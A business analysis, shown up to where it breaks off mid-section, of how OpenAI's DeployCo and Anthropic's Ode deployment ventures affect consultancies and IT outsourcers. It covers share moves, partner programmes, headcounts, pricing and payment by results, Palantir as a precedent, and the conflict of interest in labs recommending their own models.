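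Accenture's shares had their worst day on 18 June, after the company forecast less revenue than analysts had expected. Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Forecast Sends Stock Tumbling a Record 20%* (2026) attributed the weak forecast to AI and to clients who had paused work because of the conflict in the Middle East. Accenture's shares closed almost 18% lower and Capgemini's fell 8.9%, according to HFS Research's *Accenture slide puts AI consulting trade in focus* (2026). The S&P 500 was up about 1% that afternoon, according to *Stock Market Update*. AI Brief's *Accenture shares slide as investors weigh AI threat* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, said investors were unsure whether AI would reduce demand for consultants or create new competitors for them.

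The details of Accenture's results fit shrinking demand better than competition from the labs. Sherwood News (2026) reported that Accenture's consulting business did better than expected, while managed services, the ongoing operation of clients' systems, disappointed. Jain and Khandelwal (2026), in *Accenture postQ*, also found that bookings were weak mainly in managed services. DeployCo and Ode mostly design and install new systems, so competition from them should have hurt consulting first. Sherwood News suggested that clients might be taking Accenture's advice on AI and then doing the rest themselves.

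War also explains some of the weakness. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), Accenture said the conflict had cost it about $400 million in sales in the quarter, or around 2% of its revenue. The pessimism also did not last. Barchart's *Accenture Stock* (2026) valued the company at $126.6 billion on 31 August. Three weeks before the shares fell, Barchart's *Is Accenture Stock Underperforming the Dow?* (2026) had valued it at $117.4 billion.

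Capgemini's shares had fallen 29.4% in 2026 by the day in late May when the company published new financial targets. Terroy, in *Capgemini slides as mid-term targets point to softer free cash flow*, attributed that day's fall to the targets.

### Indian outsourcers

Indian firms are more exposed to the loss of hours because more of their business is routine work that clients buy in bulk. They also face competition from AI-native firms, meaning firms built around AI from the start, which S&P Global Ratings warned in July could erode Indian companies' revenue over the next three years. *IT companies risk losing ground to AI-native firms* (Das, 2026) reported that S&P considered TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro better placed than smaller companies because they have more money, more clients and a wider range of services. DeployCo and Ode are AI-native firms, but so are many start-ups that have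 no connection with a lab.

Growth figures from the spring suggest that the large IT services firms face competition from smaller ones. In the quarter to June, revenue rose 16% at Persistent and by about a third at Coforge, another mid-sized Indian firm, compared with 1% to 3% at the four giants. Fersht told Reuters that smaller firms were winning work by sending senior people quickly and being flexible on price. This undermines S&P's view that size protects a company. The figures are weaker evidence of the labs' effect, because their ventures had barely started by June.

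Executives at Indian firms tend to play down the danger. Salil Parekh, the chief executive of Infosys, told Das that large organisations depend on layers of processes and knowledge, some of it unwritten, which "off-the-shelf AI tools" cannot easily replicate. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that software alone will replace Infosys, but a weaker one to the threat from DeployCo, whose engineers go into customers' offices to learn those processes. Infosys still has a head start with clients it has served for years.

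Sudhir Singh, who runs Coforge, expects new work in monitoring models, retraining agents and controlling what they do. In late November, the broker Systematix similarly expected companies to keep needing help with integrating AI and managing data, even as automation put pressure on labour-based business models, according to webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026). If both are right, Indian firms could keep their revenue and still need fewer people. Several large employers had already cut their staff by as much as 6% in 2026, according to Semafor.

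### Small AI services firms

Small AI specialists compete most directly with the ventures. They offer the same service, often with teams of a similar size, and have no income from large outsourcing contracts to rely on if they lose projects. The ventures are also possible buyers of these firms.

A small firm that stays independent may find it harder to win work from companies that the ventures' investors own. Blackstone, for example, has a reason to recommend Ode to its companies over a rival. Independent firms may also have to pay more to keep their engineers, since the labs are competing for the same people.

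On the other hand, clients that do not want advice from a company that sells its own model may prefer an independent firm. Most small firms are private, with no share prices or public accounts, so it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

### Lost contracts and lower prices

None of these news and analyst reports names a contract that a consultancy or IT services firm lost to DeployCo or Ode, or a price that one cut to compete with them. Such cases may still exist, because firms seldom publicize lost contracts, and company filings and earnings calls may mention some that the press missed. Large outsourcing contracts also run for years, so many clients have not yet had a natural opportunity to switch.

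There is plenty of evidence that clients are paying less because of AI. Reuters reported in August that clients wanted steep price cuts and were using AI to do some of the work in-house. Jimit Arora, the chief executive of Everest Group, called it "a desperate market for the service providers". More contracts now use outcome-based pricing, which ties the fee to measured results instead of hours worked. About 80% of TCS's contracts for finance, human resources and similar business services are priced this way, double the share in late 2023, according to one person with knowledge of the matter.

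Much of this pressure began before the ventures did. In September 2025 Cognizant's finance chief, Jatin Dalal, said that clients were revisiting their contracts to get more of the savings from AI (Bardia, 2025, *Clients nudge IT firms to redo contracts as AI spells savings*). People familiar with HCLTech's June 2025 contract with the German energy company E.ON told Reuters that HCLTech would receive nothing in the first year, and that later payments would depend on efficiency gains and other results.

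Before Anthropic announced its venture, Nearshore Americas' *Global Clients Demand that Indian Firms Slash Fees* reported that clients were asking for discounts of up to 30% and that analysts estimated 20% to 30% of contracts were being reopened. Kalra's figure in August was similar, at 25% to 30%. HFS Research's *AI drives IT contract renegotiations within 24 months as pricing models shift* (2026) reported that, by the end of June, AI's productivity gains were leading clients to renegotiate some contracts within 24 months of signing them.

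The ventures may have strengthened clients' bargaining position, because a client can now threaten to hire a lab instead. This would be hard to detect, since a client could make the threat without contacting DeployCo or Ode.

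## The view that consultancies will remain partners

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from their models, so they benefit when anyone, including an Accenture consultant, installs those models well. They also have too few engineers to serve every large company themselves. On this view, a lab would be foolish to fight the firms that bring it customers, and both labs are spending money to recruit more such firms.

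Anthropic said consultancies would remain partners when it announced its venture, Ode. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, called the lab's partnerships with systems integrators "central to how Claude reaches large enterprises". In *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026), Anthropic promised to keep investing in its work with firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. It also said the venture would join the Claude Partner Network, its programme for firms that help customers use Claude. Ode would leave the largest companies to the integrators, which would belong to the same programme.

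### What each side gets

OpenAI made its first big agreements with consultancies before it launched DeployCo. *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (OpenAI, 2026), published in February, announced multi-year partnerships with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini to help clients use Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents. BCG and McKinsey would mainly advise executives on how to reorganise, while Accenture and Capgemini would also connect Frontier to clients' systems and data.

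OpenAI (2026) opened a much wider programme, the OpenAI Partner Network, in June, committing $150 million and aiming to certify 300,000 consultants by the end of the year. That comes to $500 per consultant if OpenAI spends all the money on training them, so the partner firms will have to bear most of the cost through their consultants' working time. Partners rise through three tiers according to their sales, technical ability and experience. BCG (2026) announced in July that it had reached the highest tier.

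Anthropic started its partner network about three months before OpenAI's, and Channel Dive said the two labs were following "a parallel playbook". Steve Corfield, who runs Anthropic's partnerships, put the network's 2026 budget at $100 million, according to Northeast Herald's *Anthropic launches $100M Claude Partner Network to accelerate enterprise AI adoption*.

| Arrangement | What the consultancy provides | What the consultancy gets |
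|---|---|---|
| Frontier Alliances | Dedicated teams with staff certified on OpenAI's technology | Technical help, information about future products, access to OpenAI's researchers |
| OpenAI Partner Network | Sales, trained staff and a record of successful projects | Training, joint selling and a rank that customers can see |
| Claude Partner Network | Certified staff, at least 1,000 for the top tier | Training, technical support and shared investment |
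| A stake in DeployCo | Money, and possibly introductions to clients | A share of the returns, and possibly work alongside DeployCo |

In each case the lab can sell its models without employing the people who install them. It also gets access to clients' senior executives, whom consultancies have often advised for years.

Through a pilot called Forward Deployed Experts, OpenAI is teaching its methods to qualified staff at a few partner firms, who also work more closely with its forward deployed engineers. OpenAI would have little reason to train other firms to do its engineers' work if it wanted all of that work for itself, though it might do so for a few years until DeployCo had enough engineers of its own.

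The labs have reportedly put more of their own money into the ventures than into their partner programmes. OpenAI's initial $500 million for DeployCo is more than three times its commitment to partners, and Anthropic's $300 million for Ode is three times its partner budget for 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean the labs care less about their partners, because the labs received shares in the ventures and could get their money back, and the consultancies already pay the salaries of the people they train.

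### Why a consultancy might fund a rival

Axios offered both a cynical and a generous interpretation of why Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey invested in DeployCo. In the generous one, the firms would learn more about OpenAI's abilities and plans and could pass this on to clients.

That explanation fits Bain better than the other consultancies. In February, OpenAI had promised McKinsey and Capgemini insight into its plans without asking them to buy shares. It made the same promise to BCG and Accenture, which are not among DeployCo's named investors. Bain had no such agreement, so a stake might have given it the insight that its competitors already had.

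McKinsey and Capgemini may have invested in DeployCo to get work from its projects. OpenAI wrote that DeployCo would work "closely with and alongside" its Frontier Alliance partners to help companies adopt AI and manage the changes it brings. If DeployCo built a system to handle an insurer's claims, for example, the insurer might also need to replace an old database and retrain thousands of employees. DeployCo has too few people to do all of that, and as investors, McKinsey and Capgemini would be obvious firms to recommend.

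A stake might also have helped a consultancy stand out from other partners. Only four of the ten best AI consultancies in an early 2026 evaluation were launch partners for Frontier, according to Forrester's *IBM Validates OpenAI's Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy*. Within months, PwC and Bain had joined the wider network, and a partnership with OpenAI had become less distinctive.

The financial return is a less convincing reason, at least for a small stake. The amounts the three firms invested are not public. If Capgemini invested $50 million and received the 17.5% return reported for the private equity firms, compounded annually, it would be due about $112 million after five years, a gain of $62 million. But if DeployCo took 1% of Capgemini's annual revenue of about €24 billion, Capgemini would lose roughly €33 million of operating profit a year at its current margin, or about €165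 million over five years.

The consultancies that invested in DeployCo can still work with OpenAI's competitors. Bain joined the top tier of Anthropic's partner network in August, and the two firms were already working for clients together (Anthropic, *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network*, 2026). If OpenAI starts to take Bain's clients, Bain can recommend Claude instead. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to treat Bain well, although the threat is weaker when clients choose a model before they hire a consultant.

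Ode's investors also have such connections. Apollo, which backs Ode, bought the IT services firm Trace3 through one of its funds in 2025. Trace3 announced its own partnership with Anthropic in August and sells a programme for introducing Claude, according to Millward. Apollo can make money whether a company hires Ode or Trace3, so it has less reason than Blackstone to favour Ode over other partners.

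### Hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of consultants

The ventures are far smaller than the largest services firms. *Capgemini Q3 revenue rises 11.7% as AI demand drives second upgrade* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives Capgemini's headcount, and Outlook Business' *Accenture's FY25 Revenue Up 7% YoY, AI Deal Bookings Double* gives Accenture's. The Accenture figures are more than a year old.

| Group | People | Date |
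|---|---|---|
| Accenture, all staff | 779,273 | August 2025 |
| Accenture, AI and data staff | Nearly 77,000 | 2025 |
| Capgemini, all staff | 417,500 | September 2026 |
| Bain, all staff | 19,000 | August 2026 |
| Bain, AI, data and engineering experts | More than 1,500 | August 2026 |
| DeployCo, engineers | Hundreds | July 2026 |
| Ode, engineers | About 160 | August 2026 |

TCS and Infosys also employ hundreds of thousands of people each. DeployCo and Ode probably have fewer than 1,000 engineers between them. If each engineer brought in $500,000 a year, the two ventures would need about 7,400 engineers to take 5% of Accenture's annual revenue.

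Total headcount exaggerates the consultancies' size advantage over the ventures, because most of Accenture's employees do not build AI systems. Even among its AI and data staff, many do work that has little to do with the labs' models. Bain's 1,500 experts are a better comparison, and they outnumber the ventures' engineers by a much smaller margin. DeployCo and Ode could compete seriously with a strategy firm's technical team long before they could threaten Accenture as a whole.

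The number of consultants trained on each lab's models is harder to establish. OpenAI wrote in February that Accenture had begun giving ChatGPT Enterprise to tens of thousands of its staff and had trained more people through OpenAI's certifications than any other firm, but did not say how many. Bain has given Claude to all 19,000 employees, while the top tier of Anthropic's network requires only 1,000 certified practitioners. Many employees without certification may use Claude for research or spreadsheets, which does not prepare them to install a reliable system at a bank.

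A venture could close some of the gap by buying a large firm. Capgemini's headcount grew by 62,800 in a year, mainly because it bought the outsourcing company WNS. But a purchase like that would bring DeployCo many people who run clients' routine operations and few who specialise in AI.

### Results since the summer

Accenture reported much better results on 1 October than in June. In the quarter to August, its revenue rose 6% to $18.7 billion and its new bookings, the value of the contracts that clients sign, rose 4% to $22.2 billion (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*). Bookings are an early sign of future revenue.

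The recovery was clearest in managed services, where weak bookings had worried Jain and Khandelwal in June. Li reports in *AI“砸饭碗”担忧暂缓*, a Chinese report on the results, that Accenture booked $12.8 billion of this work, about 1.4 times the quarter's managed services revenue. Consulting revenue, where competition from DeployCo and Ode should show first, rose 6%. Accenture might have grown faster without the ventures, but the results rule out a large loss of business to them so far.

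Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, called AI "a tailwind". About 100 clients began their first advanced AI projects with the firm during the quarter, bringing the total for the year to more than 400. This shows that demand is spreading, but the counts don't measure how much those clients spend. In the year to August 2025, Accenture had $5.9 billion in advanced AI bookings and $2.7 billion in advanced AI revenue, about 4% of its total revenue. Neither Fairfield nor Li gives a comparable figure for 2026.

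Li reports that more than 65% of Accenture's bookings are now for fixed-price projects. If AI lets Accenture finish these projects with fewer people, it keeps the savings, at least until the client negotiates a lower price. Accenture plans to keep adding staff in 2027, but more slowly. It could therefore remain a successful partner of the labs while offering fewer new jobs.

Capgemini's results are weaker than they first appear. Capgemini (2026) reported third-quarter revenue growth of 11.7% before currency effects and raised its forecast for the year, but that growth includes revenue from two acquisitions, WNS and Cloud4C. The company expects growth of only 3% to 4% in the fourth quarter, probably because the figures for late 2025 already include WNS. Its largest business, which builds and runs clients' software, grew by 3.5%.

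Aiman Ezzat, Capgemini's chief executive, said that clients wanted to use AI across their whole companies but first had to modernise their data and older technology. This is a good reason to expect the labs to bring work to integrators, because the ventures' engineers are too few, and probably too expensive, to do much of that modernisation.

In Ezzat's statement and the remarks by Sweet that Fairfield reports, both executives mentioned their wider group of partners, which includes many other technology companies. Neither named OpenAI or Anthropic as having won or lost their firm any work. In March, before either venture launched, Accenture predicted that its work with newer partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir would more than double in the coming year, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026). Neither Fairfield nor Li reports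 how much of that increase has happened.

Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026) reports that Accenture aims for mid-single-digit annual revenue growth in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and faster growth after that, with AI services helping to offset pressure on revenue elsewhere.

### Whether the ventures keep to mid-sized clients

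Ode's known clients mostly fit Anthropic's description. They include Citrin Cooperman, Chamberlain and Sphera. Simplify's job-board profile, *Ode with Anthropic*, also lists LogicGate, which makes risk and compliance software. None is among the world's largest companies. But these are only a few of Ode's several dozen clients, and companies that let a supplier use their names may not be typical.

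It is not clear whether Ode still works for Netflix and Pepsi, which were clients of Casper Studios. If it does, the two companies are exceptions, though Casper's dozen consultants could handle only small projects for them.

Ode has not promised to serve only mid-sized companies. In the July press release published by Hellman & Friedman, Garvan Doyle of Anthropic described Ode as a partner for "mid-size companies", but Ode's chief executive, Chris Taylor, spoke of "companies everywhere".

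OpenAI never proposed such a boundary for DeployCo. Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and BBVA are all large, as are many of the long-standing OpenAI customers that DeployCo planned to favour. Companies of this size often already use Accenture, Capgemini or McKinsey. The consultancies might work alongside DeployCo at these companies, but they cannot assume it will leave these clients to them.

The overlap at mid-sized companies affects smaller partners more. Colleen Kapase, who leads OpenAI's partner programme, said in CRN's *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* that AI specialists with 100 to 150 employees had as much of a place in the programme as the largest firms. Tomoro was that size when OpenAI agreed to buy it. Millward wrote that Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon Web Services, like OpenAI, present their forward deployed engineers as a complement to such firms. But a specialist that installs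 Claude at regional banks has to compete with Ode without having Anthropic's engineers in its own team.

The division of clients by size therefore holds only loosely for Ode and does not exist for DeployCo. Anthropic may also be unable to enforce the division, since it appears to own only about a fifth of Ode and the other owners would profit from a large client as much as from a mid-sized one. Anthropic could decline to lend its engineers for a large client's project, but it would then be turning down a customer for Claude.

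## Whether the ventures can grow and make money

DeployCo and Ode would have to grow a great deal to take much work from consultancies or win the labs many customers. They may find clients easily. According to Zhao, TPG partner Peter McGoohan told the Wall Street Journal that the market for AI services would eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Parekh reported that Ode's chief executive called its pipeline of customers immense, though both men have an interest in making such claims. But even a services firm with more clients than it can handle may earn little from them, and neither venture has published its revenue or profit.

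### Why services usually earn less than software

A services firm has to hire more people to earn much more revenue, and it has to pay them even when they have no client. Suppose an engineer costs $400,000 a year, as Activant assumed, and the firm charges $3,000 a day for the engineer's work. The firm recovers that cost after about 133 paid days. With 200 paid days it takes in $600,000 and keeps a third of it. With 160 it keeps only 17%. The firm has to pay for managers, offices and finding clients out of what it keeps.

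Accenture's accounts for the year to August 2025 show a gross margin of about 32%, meaning it kept about 32 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the work itself. Palantir, which sells software, kept 80 cents in 2024.

Investors pay more for a business that can grow without adding staff. In late August, Accenture's market value was about 1.7 times its annual revenue. At that ratio, DeployCo would need almost $6 billion in annual revenue to justify its reported pre-money valuation of $10 billion. If each engineer brought in $500,000 a year, it would need nearly 12,000 engineers. The investors must expect DeployCo to grow much faster than Accenture or to keep more of its revenue as profit, although OpenAI's guaranteed return protects them if they are wrong.

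### How many clients the engineers can serve

If DeployCo had 300 engineers, a number chosen for illustration, and sent them out in teams of three, it could serve 100 clients at once, or about 5% of the more than 2,000 businesses that its partners sponsor. The number it could serve in a year depends on how long each team stays. The table gives three cases within OpenAI's reported range of team sizes and job lengths.

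| Engineers per client | Length of job | Clients at once | Clients per year | Time to serve 2,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 300 | 1,200 | Less than 2 years |
| 3 | 6 months | 100 | 200 | 10 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 60 | 30 | 67 years |

Many of the 2,000 businesses will not want DeployCo's help. If only one in ten did, 300 engineers could serve them all in a year on the middle assumptions. But the table also leaves out upkeep. If every ten finished systems kept one engineer busy, taking on 200 new clients a year would tie up 20 of the 300 engineers after the first year and 40 after the second. The firm would have to hire more people each year to keep taking on the same number of new clients.

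Tomoro's growth before its sale suggests that revenue can rise faster than headcount. Its monthly revenue grew tenfold in a year while its staff quadrupled, according to Digital Applied (2026), citing The Next Web, so revenue per person rose to 2.5 times its earlier level. These figures come from Tomoro, and a young firm can get such a rise by filling idle days or charging more, but it can't keep doing either for long. The rise would be a better sign for DeployCo if Tomoro had achieved it by reusing its work.

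### Hourly and fixed fees

Hourly billing is awkward for a firm whose engineers use AI well. Ode's chief technology officer, Eddie Siegel, told the Latent Space podcast on 4 December that if Claude Code halves the hours in a project, a firm that bills by the hour needs twice as much work to earn what it did before (cited in Neely, 2026, *The billable hour has a Claude Code problem*).

With a fixed fee, the firm keeps the savings from working faster but pays for delays. The table compares a fixed fee with hourly billing for a job the firm expects to take 1,000 hours. The firm spends $200 on each hour of work and charges either $300 an hour or a fixed $300,000.

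| Hours the job takes | Profit at an hourly rate | Profit on a fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,500 | $150,000 | Nothing |

Most of Ode's clients pay a fixed fee, including all those Blackstone owns, according to Le Fil IA. LogicGate paid a few million dollars for an AI agent that helps set up new customers, which cut the setup time from 120 days to 90 or fewer. Ode has not disclosed how much labour went into the agent. If three engineers spent a year on it at $400,000 each, a $3 million fee would leave Ode a gross margin of 60%, much closer to a software company's than to Accenture's.

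Ode may not be able to charge that much for long. Once clients know that a small team can do the job, they can ask several suppliers for a price. Siegel said that Ode had taken over work from a firm that had more than 30 people on it, while Ode's own teams had long consisted of two engineers and a part-time product manager. TechCrunch similarly described the company's bet as a handful of engineers doing the work of an army of consultants. Siegel's comparison makes Ode look good, and the two teams may not have had the same job. If the comparison is roughly right, though, Ode can charge far less than the firm it replaced and still make a good profit, at least until competitors learn to work the same way.

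### Payment by results

Ode wants more of its clients to pay according to what its systems achieve. Le Fil IA reported in November that fewer than 10% paid performance bonuses. If Ode's "several dozen" clients number 50, that is at most four clients.

One client's refusal shows why the number is so small. The client was paying about $1 to process each document, and Ode expected to cut that to around 8 cents. Neely reports that Ode asked for a flat fee plus a share of whatever it saved below 20 cents a document. The client refused because it believed Ode could reach 8 cents and wanted to keep the savings.

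The public account does not give Ode's share or the number of documents, so the following figures assume that the share was half and the client processed a million documents a year.

| Cost per document after the project | Client's yearly saving before fees | Ode's yearly bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | $920,000 | $60,000 |
| 15 cents | $850,000 | $25,000 |
| 25 cents | $750,000 | Nothing |

The bonus would have been small even if everything went well. A team of three working on the system for six months would cost Ode $600,000 at Activant's rate, which a bonus of $60,000 a year would take ten years to cover. Ode would therefore have depended on the flat fee unless the client had many more documents. The client turned down the offer, under which it would have paid the flat fee plus at most 12 of the 92 cents it expected to save on each document.

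Siegel also described problems with measuring results. A system can take months to build before there is anything to measure, and some customers then barely use it. In other projects, Ode's team realised halfway through that it had been measuring the wrong thing.

Even with a good measure, a customer and its supplier can disagree about the result. Suppose a lender spends $500,000 a month processing 10,000 loan applications, and agrees to pay its supplier 20% of any saving. A year later the monthly cost is $350,000, but applications have fallen to 8,000.

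- The supplier compares the two monthly bills, finds a saving of $150,000 and asks for $30,000.
- The lender points out that 8,000 applications would have cost only $400,000 under the old system. It puts the saving at $50,000 and offers $10,000.
- The supplier replies that wages have risen by 5%, so the old system would now cost $420,000. That makes the saving $70,000 and the payment $14,000.

The lender may also have shortened its application form that year and may credit the new form with half the saving. It could settle this by processing a random tenth of applications the old way for a few months and comparing the costs, but it would then have to keep paying for a process it wanted to replace.

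Ode negotiates these terms after a client has signed, once an exploratory phase has produced data on the client's costs. The data gives both sides a better baseline, but by the time they discuss a bonus, the client also has a good idea of how much it stands to save. It can then refuse to share the savings, as Ode's document client did.

Some of Ode's managers suggested investing in clients instead, which would have given Ode a share of any rise in the clients' value. Blackstone's teams rejected this and preferred bonuses, usually tied to an EBITDA target for one division. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Buyers often use it to price a company, so a private equity firm has good reason to choose it. It suits Ode less well because a division can miss its target when a competitor cuts prices, even if Ode's system works perfectly.

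Hyde, a competitor backed by Bain Capital Ventures and General Catalyst, has gone further than Ode in tying its fees to results. Nearly half of its contracted revenue depends on results, such as meeting car sales targets, and it also charges a recurring platform fee. Hyde sends two engineers for about four weeks, so it risks much less labour on each client than a firm that stays for six months. Payment by results probably works best on short jobs where both sides already track the number that determines payment.

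### Finding and keeping engineers

Press reports in the summer said Ode had roughly 160 engineers and DeployCo had "hundreds", and neither venture appears to have published a newer figure. Ode has chosen to hire experienced engineers, "not like a bunch of kids who just learned AI", as Rodney Zemmel of Blackstone told the Journal, according to PYMNTS. Clients probably like this, but it limits how fast Ode can grow and means it doesn't earn the profit that consultancies traditionally make on junior staff. It has to earn its profit from high fees, or have AI do the work that juniors used to do.

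Engineers were still hard to find in November, when The Information reported that private equity firms and the labs were working out how to hire enough of them for the ventures. Ode's senior engineers probably earn more than the median advertised salary of about $188,000. OpenAI may also be competing with its own venture. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Is Hiring Hundreds of AI Consultants to Boost Enterprise Sales* that the lab was expanding a technical consulting team that builds custom AI systems for large companies.

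Departures would make growth harder still. A firm of 300 engineers that loses 20% of them a year has to hire 60 that year to stay the same size and 360 to double. Experienced engineers would have to spend part of their time training the new ones, so they could serve fewer clients.

WinBuzzer (2026) warned in May that Tomoro's engineers might leave before the sale closed. No source has reported a wave of departures from any of the four firms, but that is only mildly reassuring. Few people outside a private consultancy notice when an engineer resigns, and staff who plan to leave often wait until they have received a retention bonus or a block of shares. The founders are easier to track, and Siegel and Chris Taylor still ran Ode in November, six months after they sold Fractional AI.

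Anthropic is trying to increase the supply of deployment engineers. In October it announced a $100 million programme to train 10,000 of them at its customers and partners by the end of 2027, according to Le Fil IA. That is $10,000 each, enough for a serious course but not for a year of practice on real projects. If the programme works, it will do more to spread Claude than Ode could with a few hundred people, but it will also give Ode's clients and competitors thousands of people who can do some of what Ode does.

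### Rival deployment efforts

Large technology companies can put far more people on this work than the ventures can. Microsoft committed $2.5 billion and 6,000 experts to a similar service in July, according to a headline on Wallstreetcn, the Chinese news site that published Zhao's article. Many of the 6,000 probably already worked for Microsoft, which is an advantage because it did not have to recruit them. Amazon also announced plans for forward deployed engineers. Liang (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers*, wrote that Google was racing to hire these engineers too, and thought that competition in AI might come to depend less on how smart the systems are than on whether businesses can use them.

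Thrive Holdings instead buys control of traditional services businesses and rebuilds them with AI. Thrive Capital, an investor in OpenAI, started the company in 2025. PYMNTS's *Thrive Holdings Raises $2 Billion to Buy and Rewire Services Firms* (2026) relayed a report that it was raising the money from Altimeter Capital, D1 Capital Partners and SoftBank, which also has a stake in DeployCo. If Thrive makes an accounting firm more efficient, it keeps its share of the extra profit as an owner. It does not have to persuade a client to share the savings, which Ode has struggled to do. Thrive also lets the previous owners keep a substantial stake, so they have a reason to stay and make the changes work. The drawback is that Thrive has to pay for a controlling stake before it can improve anything.

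Private equity firms could also hire their own AI engineers. A firm with 100 companies could keep a central team busy and avoid paying Ode's fee. But Ode itself is the main example in PYMNTS's August article about private equity firms placing AI experts in their companies. Blackstone helped found a separate company, which suggests that it saw some advantage in sharing the cost with others and selling to outside clients. Smaller firms have even less reason to build their own team, because they have fewer companies to keep it busy.

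### Palantir's record

Palantir is the most encouraging precedent for the ventures. In its early years it sent engineers to build much of what each customer needed, and critics said it was a consultancy calling itself a software company. Its filings show how that changed.

| Year | Revenue | Gross margin | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $743 million | 67% | Loss of $580 million |
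| 2020 | $1.09 billion | 68% | Loss of $1.17 billion |
| 2021 | $1.54 billion | 78% | Loss of $520 million |
| 2022 | $1.91 billion | 79% | Loss of $374 million |
| 2023 | $2.23 billion | 81% | Profit of $210 million |
| 2024 | $2.87 billion | 80% | Profit of $462 million |

The gross margins understate the change because Palantir counted much of the cost of trial projects as sales and marketing. The company also published a "contribution margin", which deducts the costs of serving customers and of sales and marketing, but not share-based pay. This margin rose from 14% in 2018 to 21% in 2019 and 54% in 2020. The large loss in 2020 came mostly from shares that employees received around the time the company went public.

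Palantir's engineers kept meeting the same problems at different customers, such as reconciling mismatched records or limiting which data each user could see. The company built solutions into its shared platforms, so more of the work was already done for the next customer. It also wrote Apollo, software that installs and updates its products for many customers at once. According to its prospectus, a new installation took about two weeks on average by mid-2020. Palantir still sent engineers to customers, but each engineer could support much more revenue.

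Anthropic's plan for reusable deployment "templates" has the same aim, and Ode's engineers will certainly run into some problems repeatedly. Parekh reported that Ode was mapping auditors' work at two accounting firms, Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, and the second job should be easier than the first.

However, Palantir kept the rights to its software, while Ode's clients generally own what it builds for them. LogicGate, for example, is already selling its agent to other companies. Ode can reuse its methods and experience with other clients, and its contracts may let it reuse some general components, but it cannot build a Palantir-style product from code its clients own. Client ownership helps Ode attract customers but makes it harder for Ode to become a software business. DeployCo's terms are not public.

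The labs may also take the most reusable work for themselves. If 20 clients need the same connection between Claude and an accounting system, Anthropic can add it to Claude and offer it to everyone. Anthropic would then earn more from Claude, and Ode would lose something it could charge for. This matters less to OpenAI because it owns most of DeployCo.

Palantir also took 20 years to make an annual profit, from its founding in 2003 until 2023. OpenAI has reportedly guaranteed DeployCo's investors a return over only five years. The ventures start with much better tools than Palantir had, so they may not need 20 years, but five would be very quick.

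### Whether better models will do the engineers' work

AI could relieve the shortage of engineers by doing more of their work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a test in which they gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. They counted how often evaluators judged the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

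That is a very large improvement in 13 months, and a services business would be unwise to assume that progress will stop. But these freelance projects come with a written brief and all the files, and the freelancer hands over a finished product. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or being part of a team, which takes up much of a deployment engineer's time on a project.

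Writing and testing the software are the steps in an engagement that most resemble the projects in the index. Connecting a model to patients' records requires permission from whoever is responsible for them, and a hospital will not give an AI agent that permission just because it writes good code. Finding out how a job is really done depends on staff being willing to explain their shortcuts, perhaps to someone they suspect of automating their jobs. If two departments disagree about which of them should change, a manager has to decide.

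These steps limit how much automation can increase the ventures' capacity. Suppose writing and testing code take up 60% of an engineer's time, and AI takes over two-thirds of that. Each project then needs 40% less labour, so the 300 engineers in the earlier example could serve about 167 clients at once instead of 100. If AI did all the writing and testing, with no human review, they could serve 250. Serving more would require reducing the time spent on meetings, permissions and agreement. Automating the engineers' work also would not shorten a two-month security review.

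Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, sees the labs' hiring of consultants as a sign of the limits of autonomous AI, according to StationLM, a machine-written summary of a podcast. This is a fair description of the present, since OpenAI would not have needed Tomoro if models could be deployed without engineers. But the hiring is weaker evidence of future limits, because a lab that expected to automate the work in three years would still need engineers until then, and could use what they learned to train the next models.

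Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* attributed the rush for forward deployed engineers to immature AI deployments and the difficulty of managing agents. Both problems should shrink as the technology improves. At first this would probably help the ventures, since a firm on a fixed fee keeps any savings on labour. Later, clients could do more of the work with their own staff, and the ventures would have to lower their fees or concentrate on jobs that clients still found too hard or risky. Anthropic would earn money from Claude either way, but Ode's other owners would have a stake in a firm with less work to sell.

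## Whether customers should rely on one lab

DeployCo and Ode are each at least partly owned by a company that makes AI models. This gives them a reason to recommend that company's model, and more use of it, even when a cheaper model or no AI would meet the customer's needs. The customer pays for the model as long as the system runs, so a biased recommendation can cost the customer more than the engineers' fees.

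### The conflict of interest

Suppose an insurer wants to sort two million claim forms a year, and three options are accurate enough. A leading model would cost $200,000 a year, at 10 cents a form. A rival's small model would cost $40,000, at 2 cents a form, and keyword-search software would cost almost nothing. DeployCo might charge the same fee in each case. But if the leading model is OpenAI's, then OpenAI, which controls DeployCo, gets $200,000 a year from the first choice and nothing from the others.

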